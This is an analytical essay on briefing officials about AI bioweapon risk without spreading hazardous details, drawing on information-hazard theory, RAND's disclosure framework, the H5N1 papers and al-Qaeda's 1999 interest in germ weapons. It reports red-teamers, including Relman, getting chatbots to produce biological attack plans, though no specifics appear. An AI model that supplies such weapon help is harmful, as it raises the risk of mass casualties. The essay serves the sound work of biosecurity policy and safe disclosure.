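# Briefing officials on AI bioweapon risk when the details cannot be published

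## Why officials cannot simply be shown the evidence

Some AI developers, biologists and campaign groups believe that AI systems could help a person make a biological weapon, which is a bacterium, virus or toxin spread deliberately to do harm. They have raised this concern with governments since at least 2023. In July of that year, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Congress that people might soon misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Governments generally want evidence before they regulate an industry, but the most persuasive evidence of this risk is often a record of a model giving dangerous help. Showing that record to an official creates another copy of the dangerous information.

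An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot gave him a plan for a biological attack that included things he had not thought to ask about. He was so shaken that he went out for a walk. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, he asked the reporters to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared they might inspire an attack. He also would not name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

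Suppose Relman had wanted a senator to act on what he saw. If he handed over the whole transcript, it would enter an office with staff, email and shared drives, and he could not take it back. If he redacted it, the senator would learn that an expert had found something terrible but would see none of the parts that would prove it. Those parts are also the ones in dispute. When another biologist showed the newspaper worrying answers from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, replied that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act. Somebody who knows enough biology to judge the details has to read them to find out whether she is right about a particular transcript.

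The senator would also have trouble telling whether a briefer withheld a detail to protect the public or to protect a client. Relman was open about withholding details for both reasons, but a less scrupulous briefer could let one reason pass for the other.

### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper leaves out false information, and it does not estimate how serious such harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Its categories therefore help a briefer say what kind of risk a document carries, but they don't determine whether to release it.

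A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific details, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Legislators have tried to restrict such details before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet. Late in the decade Congress banned sharing them in narrow circumstances, apparently without much effect, according to Semafor.

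An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, a well-prepared physicist who is told that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Proof that something is possible also helps others to do it. After Hiroshima, governments knew that such a bomb would work before they paid for their own.

An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Suppose a locksmiths' association announces which of a thousand common locks worries it most. It hasn't taught anyone to pick a lock, but burglars now know which one to study. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has to search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and that a warning shortens the search. The better defenders become at identifying their worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to attackers. How often real attackers follow such warnings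 is a separate, empirical question. The evidence people usually cite is an al-Qaeda memo whose writer traced the group's interest in biological weapons to its enemies' public worries about them.

Sceptics and developers often reply to alarming transcripts that the information is already on the internet, which is only a partial answer. If it is true, the transcript adds little data hazard, but it may still single out one item from millions and show that a named expert was frightened by it.

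### What redaction leaves behind

Redaction means removing dangerous or confidential passages before sharing a document, and it works for data. A competent biologist can strike the names, sequences, quantities and steps from a transcript so that readers can no longer follow it as instructions. The idea hazard remains, because the transcript still shows what sort of plan the model put together. The attention hazard also remains, because readers learn that this sort of plan alarmed someone who knows the field. In Relman's case, the newspaper left out the specifics, but its readers still learned the general shape of the plan.

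Visible redactions may even make things worse. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the hidden information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

A briefer can keep removing details until the idea itself is gone, but that leaves only a statement that an expert is worried, which gives an official almost nothing to assess.

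In November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withheld the details of a biosecurity test even though the result was reassuring. For the system card (a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) of its model GPT-6.2, the company asked two experts in pandemic science to play an attacker without specialised knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. They used a version of the model without its usual guardrails. The public received only a short verdict that the model was weak at inventing new threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details stayed within the testing group because publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological insights. This risk, known as attention hazard, is a defensible reason to withhold the details, but outside readers have to trust that the experts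 found little and that what they did find was worth hiding.

### What officials have to judge

The underlying question is uplift, or how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the resources they had before. A transcript shows only what a model wrote, not whether the same person could have found the material with a search engine or carried out the task. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that AI cannot replicate the hands-on knowledge people gain by working in a laboratory.

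In their 2026 reports, OpenAI and Anthropic treat several of their models as dangerous in biology. OpenAI rates all three models of its GPT-5.6 family as "High" in biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". It gave the same rating to GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released on 30 October only to organisations it approves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In June it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Its report called this judgement "much less clear" than for previous models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5. Direct evidence from the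 laboratory is more modest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the making of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Of the 77 who could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had only the rest of the internet.

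A briefer could misuse that trial to overstate or understate the risk. So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They used models from mid-2025 and warned against reading the result as a worst case for frontier systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. But experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models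 and 12% without, and both predictions were too high. An official briefed by an alarmed expert has reason to keep that in mind.

### Who knows what, and what they want

Developers see the most evidence because they can test unreleased models with the safeguards off and see what customers ask. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases, which an outsider probably could not have found. But developers also want things from government. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reports that the heads of the three companies jointly warned Congress about the danger in June, and Axios' *Behind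 the Curtain* (2026) suggests that the people who build these systems speak more bluntly in private than in public. An official may fairly wonder how much a developer's warning is also meant to advertise the product's power or to promote rules that would burden smaller rivals more.

Outside testers know what a model produced when they questioned it, but they may know much less about what the developer changed afterwards. They do red-teaming, which means trying to make a system do harm in order to find its weaknesses, and the developer often pays for the work and controls the results. In 2023 Anthropic hired the firm Gryphon Scientific for more than 150 hours of red-teaming. Rocco Casagrande, who ran the firm, said his team's work on Claude and other models had left him concerned. Anthropic declined to discuss the findings further. Most testers seem to want the product fixed, and some also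 want tighter rules. They also have careers to protect, and one scientist who shared a transcript with the New York Times asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal.

Advocacy groups and think tanks usually hold less raw evidence, but they can bring the right people together. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, convened more than 50 people in Washington. Staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan attended. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports one participant's complaint that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. These groups want legislation or stronger safeguards, so they benefit from vivid evidence and have to guard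 against overselling it.

Government scientists are well suited to read a full transcript, because they can have both biological training and security clearance. They need access to the models and enough staff to use it. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in the autumn of 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. The funding adds capacity but also ties the lab to companies whose claims it may have to test. In the United States, several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025, including the leading scientist on the National Security Council. As of April 2026 the administration had not replaced them, though a White House official said that other staff were working on biodefence.

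Legislators and ministers are last in this line, and they make the decision. They and their staff know what a bill would cost and who would oppose it, but few of them can read a virology protocol. They want a claim they can repeat in public and defend under questioning, which is hard to do with a secret finding, even a sound one.

### From a finding to a decision

Whoever holds a finding first has to decide which parts can be made public, which can be shared only with vetted people, and which should not be shared at all. Hong and colleagues put their own trial through this kind of review even though its results were mostly reassuring. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing before it authorised the paper. Two of the funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the board. Participants in the Washington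 meeting wanted two tracks for all such work, with public findings for democratic accountability and protected channels for sensitive details.

Officials may hear the finding in a closed-door briefing, which is private but not necessarily legally secret, or in a classified one, which only people with clearance may attend. The briefer may add a demonstration, as a biologist did in 2023 by bringing a box of test tubes to a White House meeting. Officials have to decide how far to believe what they hear, including withheld evidence, which the briefer says exists but does not show them. They can ask someone independent to check it, but a reviewer without special access can use only the public record. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, had only that record when assessing Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Sometimes the people who gave the warning go public, as scientists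 did in 2026 when they gave the New York Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations.

Mistakes in sorting what to share from what to withhold are the hardest to repair later. Nobody can take back a dangerous detail once it is out, and an official cannot ask about a withheld passage if the briefer never mentioned it.

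## Deciding what to leave out and who may see it

A briefer can usually share part of a finding and withhold the rest. Findings about AI and biological weapons can be divided into layers of increasing detail, and most audiences can do their jobs with the upper ones. In Hong and colleagues' trial of novices, the top layer is the conclusion that language models gave no clear advantage on the core laboratory tasks. The second is the size of the effect, which is the gap in completion rates between the novices who had the models and those who didn't. The third is the test design, which covers who took part, how long they had and what they attempted. The fourth is the transcripts of what the models told people. The lowest layer would be the full set of steps an attacker would need to make a weapon, which the trial was designed to avoid.

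| Layer | Who needs it | What they decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Ministers, legislators, the public | Whether the problem deserves time and money |
| Size of the effect | Legislators' staff, officials who draft rules | How strict and costly a rule the risk would justify |
| Test design | Science advisers, outside researchers | Whether to believe the conclusion |
| Transcript | A few government biologists, the developer's safety team | Whether the model's advice would work, and which safeguard failed |
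| Route to a weapon | People building a defence against that route | What to block or detect |

A minister deciding whether to fund a testing laboratory gains nothing from a protocol she cannot read. But the upper layers mean little on their own. Officials who saw only the trial's two completion rates would not learn how little the trial could detect, and they might mistake an inconclusive result for a reassuring one. So a briefer who leaves out a layer has to explain in the rest of the briefing how far officials can rely on the finding.

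Test designs can also reveal sensitive information. An attacker who sees a list of tasks ranked by difficulty learns where experts expect amateurs to fail. The briefer can tell officials the number and general type of tasks and share the ranking only with the people who check the work.

### Three rules for hazardous findings

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues propose three rules for choices like these. They object to the usual picture of a single scale from openness to secrecy. The same fact can be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state but useless to a lone terrorist, so how openly to share it depends on who is likely to use it as well as on what it says.

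Their first rule is to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anyone does it. By the time a result exists, colleagues have heard about it, and a public dispute over whether to release it draws more attention to it. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone could use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Another group at the same institution argued that the team could have predicted the result and should not have attempted the work.

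Lewis and colleagues suggest judging a hazard in advance by asking how much the information would add to what is already widely available. Many attacks need several pieces of knowledge, and the most dangerous piece to release is the one that is hardest to find, which may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. A fact that is harmless today also becomes more dangerous if the technique it depends on gets cheaper. To follow this advice, a team that tests chatbots would agree, before sending the first prompt, where to store the records, who may read them and which layers it intends to publish.

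The second rule is to work out how and how much the information would help both good and bad actors. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, they probably know the easy facts already, so sharing those facts adds little risk. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never have found even an easy fact on their own. Much of the worry about AI concerns this larger group, so sharing information may be dangerous even if an expert could have found it anyway.

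Lewis and colleagues also compared worst cases. They thought a new type of botulinum toxin could at worst be used as a weapon of terror, not cause a global catastrophe, and they leaned towards at least limited disclosure. Vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so they wanted a stronger justification for publishing the mousepox work, even though some experts credited that paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

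The third rule is to disclose in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Whoever holds the information can check who gets access, avoid pointing out a misuse that readers might miss, or write in terms that only specialists follow. Lewis and colleagues concede that each method has drawbacks and may stop working as science becomes easier to enter. Specialist language looks especially weak now, since a reader can ask a chatbot to explain it.

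These rules list what a briefer should consider, but they don't set a limit on acceptable risk or specify who decides when a researcher and her manager disagree.

### RAND's disclosure framework

The Meselson Center, the part of RAND that works on biological threats, has tried to turn such principles into an office procedure. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues describe it in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (October 2025). They wrote it for research like RAND's own, including work on AI in biology, which US rules built around lists of dangerous pathogens often miss. They warn that a laboratory would need to adapt it.

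It starts with a two-part form. The lead researcher fills in Part I, which has ten questions and typically takes less than half an hour, and submits it with the project proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. If the answer is "no", the researcher can skip the other hazard questions. If it is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the worrying information, the harm it could do, how severe that harm might be and who could exploit it, then proposes precautions and a plan for releasing the results. Part I also covers the project's benefits, including those society would lose if the researcher never did the work or kept it restricted.

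Managers review the answers and decide whether the project goes ahead. If it does, the team completes Part II within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint, when it should know more about what it is producing. Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. In four of them, the team scores the likelihood of the risks from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), on a scale that Atanda and colleagues adapted from US intelligence agencies. Others cover how well anyone could prevent, detect or trace misuse, and four of those count toward a consequence score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

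The team averages each set of scores, converts the averages into what the framework calls anchored scores, and looks up the pair on a five-by-five matrix. The matrix assigns the project to one of four risk groups:

- At low risk, the project proceeds without restrictions.
- At intermediate risk, the team publishes its results without the hazardous parts, such as the methods or sensitive data.
- At high risk, the team publishes nothing and shares results only with selected people who need to know them.
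- At critical risk, the centre does not do the research.

For example, a project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate group. Managers give the group the most weight but also read the written answers before they decide. At the end of the project, the team completes both parts of the form again in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

For hard cases, managers can convene what the framework calls an independent review entity, a panel of RAND staff and outside experts. The panel can recommend full publication, redacted methods, restricted circulation or, rarely, no release. Its independence is limited because managers choose when to convene it and make the final decision. An official who hears that a finding passed this "independent review" should ask who picked the reviewers and whether anyone overruled them.

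Atanda and colleagues have tested the procedure only lightly. They refined the questions in a tabletop exercise with invented scenarios and did dry runs on existing RAND projects, but they report no results from either. A reader cannot tell whether two teams would score the same project alike, or whether a score ever changed what RAND published. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The consequence score is also a weak point, because it draws on questions that they say may be beyond a research team's expertise. They accept "I don't know" as an answer, which leaves those questions to managers.

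The high-risk outcome matters most to someone planning a briefing, because it allows selected people to see what the public may not. But one member of the expert panel that RAND consulted said that once the government has a piece of information, it is very difficult to control where it goes next, even when the holder shared it only with those who needed it.

### Counting the expected deaths

Risk matrices handle small probabilities badly. Atanda and colleagues point out that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall into the same box, although the second is a hundred times as likely. For events that are very unlikely but very grave, they recommend calculating the expected harm directly. Most decisions about evidence on biological weapons involve such events.

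The calculation gives a simple rule. Share a layer with an audience if

*expected harm averted > added probability of misuse × loss if misuse occurs*

Suppose a research group has a finding that could, in the worst case, help someone cause 1,000,000 deaths, and it can either publish the finding or brief twenty officials. The group guesses that publishing would add 1 in 100,000 to the probability of that attack, but that the publicity would lead to better defences and avert 4 expected deaths. It guesses that a briefing would add only 1 in 10,000,000 and avert 3 expected deaths, because officials can do much of what is needed without the public knowing the details.

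| Option | Added probability | Expected deaths added | Expected deaths averted | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Brief twenty officials | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 3 | +2.9 |
| Publish, with a lower guess at the risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 | +3 |

On the first guess, the briefing is much better than publishing, and publishing is worse than saying nothing. If publishing adds only 1 in 1,000,000 to the probability, publishing is slightly better than the briefing. The two options tie when it adds 1.1 in 1,000,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, because there is no long record of similar disclosures to count. Two careful people could disagree by a factor of ten and reach opposite decisions without either having made a mistake. RAND's matrix wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would give every probability in the table the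 lowest likelihood score.

The briefing's estimated added risk of 1 in 10,000,000 depends on a guess about how likely officials are to leak the material. If the briefing adds risk only when the material leaks in full, the estimate assumes a 1% chance of a full leak, or about 1 in 2,000 for each of the twenty officials. If each official instead had a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would rise to about 18%, and the briefing would add roughly 1.8 expected deaths instead of 0.1. Briefing would still lead to fewer expected deaths than silence, but the difference would shrink from 2.9 to about 1.2. With five officials, the possibility of a leak would add only about half an expected death, so a smaller meeting is better if those five can do as much as twenty.

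The group can also apply the rule to each layer of detail separately. Once officials know the conclusion and the size of the effect, showing them the transcript would probably avert almost no additional deaths in most cases, so even a tiny added risk is too much. Showing it to the one biologist whose verdict the others will rely on may avert more.

When the totals are close, the order of release matters because publication cannot be undone. Briefing officials first leaves a group free to publish later. Lewis and colleagues likewise treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But delay also harms people, in this example those whom earlier publicity would have saved.

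### The bird-flu papers of 2011–12

The US government once tried to make public only the conclusions of hazardous research and give the details to a vetted group. The research was on H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted it to the journal *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

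The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. It did not know that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). The government then sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members voted for redaction. On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's advice in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board's nonbinding advice was that the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

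The board was matching the level of detail to the audience. Paul Keim, the microbial geneticist who chaired it, told CIDRAP News (2012), a service published by a University of Minnesota research centre, that the redacted papers could steer policymakers towards building up defences against flu. Scientists who tracked the virus in the wild might also need the details, so that they knew which mutations to look for. The plan therefore depended on a way to get the full papers to those scientists and nobody else.

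No system existed for distributing the details to scientists who requested them. John Steinbruner and colleagues at the University of Maryland had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one. He said they told the board this, to no effect, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Keim said that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job". The journals still made their cooperation conditional on such a system, and *Science* asked for a written plan covering every responsible scientist who requested the details.

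Officials spent the winter looking for a way to limit who could see the results and ran into several obstacles. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that since 1985 US policy had allowed basic research to be either published openly or classified, with nothing in between. Classification was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories. Government vetting could also trigger export controls, because basic research is exempt only if it is free of security review before publication. In addition, an international agreement links countries' sharing of flu samples to a share in the benefits of the resulting research. Countries that had supplied samples might have seen restricted results as a breach and stopped sending more.

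Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting until January 2013. CIDRAP News and Holtcamp put the number of researchers at 39, while a later report by the board puts it at 36. On 16 and 17 February 2012 the World Health Organization brought a small group to Geneva, where most participants favoured publishing both papers in full at a later date. They objected to redaction mainly because they saw no quick way to share the details with those who needed them. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had paid for the work, both attended and disagreed with the majority.

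The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) clearly gives these dates, although the Congressional Research Service puts the meeting in April. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing from security officials. They then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification.

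The majority judged that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and new unpublished data had persuaded them that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. One author had also clarified that the altered virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The six dissenters read the same revised manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the mutations.

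But the members' options had changed as well. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that the government told them it had still not found an access mechanism. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* (2012) reports that officials had in effect ruled out redaction, which left full publication or none. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter of 12 April, later leaked to *Nature*, that the meeting favoured flu researchers with a stake in the outcome. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had attended in two decades of biosecurity work.

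Amy Patterson, the NIH official in charge of science policy, rejected these charges point by point. CIDRAP News, whose publisher Osterholm directed, reported her reply in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, and that many members had found the briefing thorough and helpful, but she could not discuss its contents. The briefing may have swayed the vote, but because it was secret, outsiders cannot tell which of the two opposing assessments of it is right.

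The board never ranked its reasons, so it is also hard to say how much the lack of a mechanism for limited sharing mattered. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for the details and no agency would take the job on. The new evidence was probably real and relevant too. But the board voted between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so the vote can't show that full publication was better than limited sharing, which the whole board had preferred in December.

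The government accepted the new advice in April, when Collins (2012) said in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had clear value for public health. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* later published Fouchier's. *Nature*'s editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper or showing them only to selected readers.

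Funders drew the lesson that they should look for hazards earlier. A White House policy of March 2012 told federal agencies to review the research they pay for, identify projects on listed pathogens that could be misused, and agree a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk. If the plan was not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it. In November the board added guidance on when H5N1 research might need restricted communication. It described four warning signs:

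- The work produces a more dangerous virus that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the results with little extra information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

The board left open whether a study must show all four signs, and said its own 12-to-6 split showed that such decisions rest on informed but subjective judgement. AI developers and testers face similar questions about a transcript. The last sign is the hardest for them too, because a model that supplies missing skills changes how much extra help an attacker needs.

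### What two system cards leave out

AI developers divide findings this way whenever they publish a system card. They choose which layers to make public, except in reports required by law.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 states that the model was weak at inventing new threats and summarises the two experts' test, but omits the model's ideas, citing attention hazard. This explanation tells readers what kind of material is missing and why, but not how weak the model was. OpenAI could probably have reported how many ideas the experts rated, on what scale, and how often they agreed, without describing any of the ideas.

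Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 states a conclusion for each of its two thresholds. It also describes the judgement on new weapons as "much less clear", so an official can see where the company is unsure and roughly how confident it is. OpenAI's short verdict gives no such indication. But Anthropic's phrase only summarises the evidence, and it doesn't show whether the model narrowly missed the threshold on every test or the results were mixed. An official would need to ask different questions in a private meeting in each case.

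The two companies differ most in how much they say about their uncertainty. OpenAI explains its omission well but does not say how confident it is in its verdict, while Anthropic discloses that its judgement was difficult. Neither verdict includes the size of the effect, which a legislator would need to weigh a rule's burdens against its benefits. In a briefing, she could reasonably ask for that number first, since it contains no biological detail.

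### When caution becomes a habit

Researchers whose work might be wrong have an incentive to withhold details, because citing security earns them credit for responsibility and makes their work harder to check and correct. Withholding can have this effect even when the caution is sincere.

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger was much smaller than the first papers claimed, and the secrecy had made that harder to discover. Keim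 wrote afterwards that it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.

Restricting access to a frightening transcript could also hide the model's mistakes. If only the original team had read the transcripts from Hong and colleagues' trial, the models' frequent bad advice might have stayed hidden along with any hazardous details.

Figures from biology suggest that little work needs this treatment. When NIH applied the 2012 policy, it found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins and classed 10 of them (about 1.3%) as research of concern. Holtcamp describes two other surveys by NIH investigators. In one, a first screening of 3,444 progress summaries flagged 2.9% as open to misuse. In the other, a screening of 734 research registrations flagged 1.6% as potentially of concern, but after a closer look the reviewers decided that none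 of the results could readily cause public harm. These percentages don't carry over to AI testing, because testers set out to provoke dangerous answers and a larger share of their transcripts will deserve protection.

The remedy that fits the botulinum case is to hold people accountable for each omission. In 2012 the board started from the principle that researchers should communicate freely unless the information could be directly misused to pose a significant, near-term risk or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold information. A briefer can meet it by saying which layer is missing, giving a reason specific to that layer and naming a qualified person outside the team who has read it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on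 criteria for redacting or delaying methods, and that secure platforms give legitimate researchers access while recording who looked at what.

Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions log their decisions and consider publishing anonymised cases or overall statistics. An official could then see whether an organisation withholds one finding in fifty or nearly all of them. She could also ask for a date for reconsidering each omission, because a detail that was dangerous before a treatment existed may be safe to release afterwards. These steps don't expose any transcripts, and neither does publishing the number of people tested, the comparison group and the scoring method. Those details would rarely help an attacker, and they would let outside scientists spot a badly run study.

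## Whether public warnings give attackers the idea

Attention hazard is the risk of pointing people to dangerous information that is already available. It is the broadest reason a briefer can give for staying quiet, because it applies even to a warning with no technical detail. If the risk is large, scientists and developers should say very little in public about AI and biological weapons, but if it is small, their silence protects almost nobody and deprives the public of a debate.

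People often treat the hazard as a single claim, but it has five steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. An official or expert warns in public. Transcripts and newspapers can confirm this.
2. A hostile group notices. Evidence for this has to come from the group's own words, or from a defector or prisoner.
3. The group becomes more interested in such weapons. To establish that, a historian also has to know what it wanted before.
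4. The group tries to make one. Spending, recruitment and equipment leave traces.
5. The group gets further than it would have without the warning. This requires a comparison with the same group in a world where nobody warned it, and historians can only guess at that.

The fifth step matters most, because a group that takes an interest but fails has not made a weapon. The best evidence is about the second and third steps.

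### Al-Zawahiri's message

On 12 November 2001, the night before Kabul fell to the Northern Alliance, someone stole two computers from an al-Qaeda office there. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter whose laptop had been smashed, bought them for $1,100. ArtsJournal (2004) reports that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them. It quotes Cullison calling the find "unique in the experience of journalists" who cover radical Islam.

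The files included a message that al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce much of it in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, and he noted that the enemy had been thinking about them since before the First World War. Despite the danger, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, had kept voicing concern about how simple they were to make from materials that were easy to get.

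Al-Zawahiri's remark is unusually direct evidence that a hostile group noticed a warning and grew more interested. He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. His remark also weakens the common objection that everybody already knows about germ warfare. As a trained surgeon who had spent years planning violence, he must have known in some sense that these weapons existed, but by his own account al-Qaeda had still not considered them seriously.

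But in the message, al-Zawahiri didn't identify the warnings or say when he heard them. He was also trying to win Atef's support for a project, and an enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for pursuing it, so he may have exaggerated how much that fear influenced him.

Al-Qaeda had also wanted weapons of mass destruction for years. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, reports that the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. He describes a manuscript, apparently by a member of its ruling council, that recounts an internal debate about using such weapons to deter the United States. In his account, the biological programme began around 1999, possibly because the nuclear one had stalled. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center reports that al-Qaeda escalated its chemical and biological work after moving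 from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996. The chemical work may have started earlier, since prosecutors questioned a defector, Jamal al-Fadl, about chemical weapons that al-Qaeda had allegedly made in Khartoum, according to testimony quoted in The New York Review of Books.

At most, therefore, the warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to another kind of weapon. They did not give it the wish to kill on a large scale. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, instead traced the group's interest in such weapons to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be true, since the Tokyo attack also prompted many of the warnings.

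### How far the programme got

Atef and al-Zawahiri started their programme in May 1999, under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. After several months al-Zawahiri dismissed the early work as "wasted effort and money", according to *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a study for the US Army War College by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg. Leitenberg thinks this first effort was aimed at a chemical weapon.

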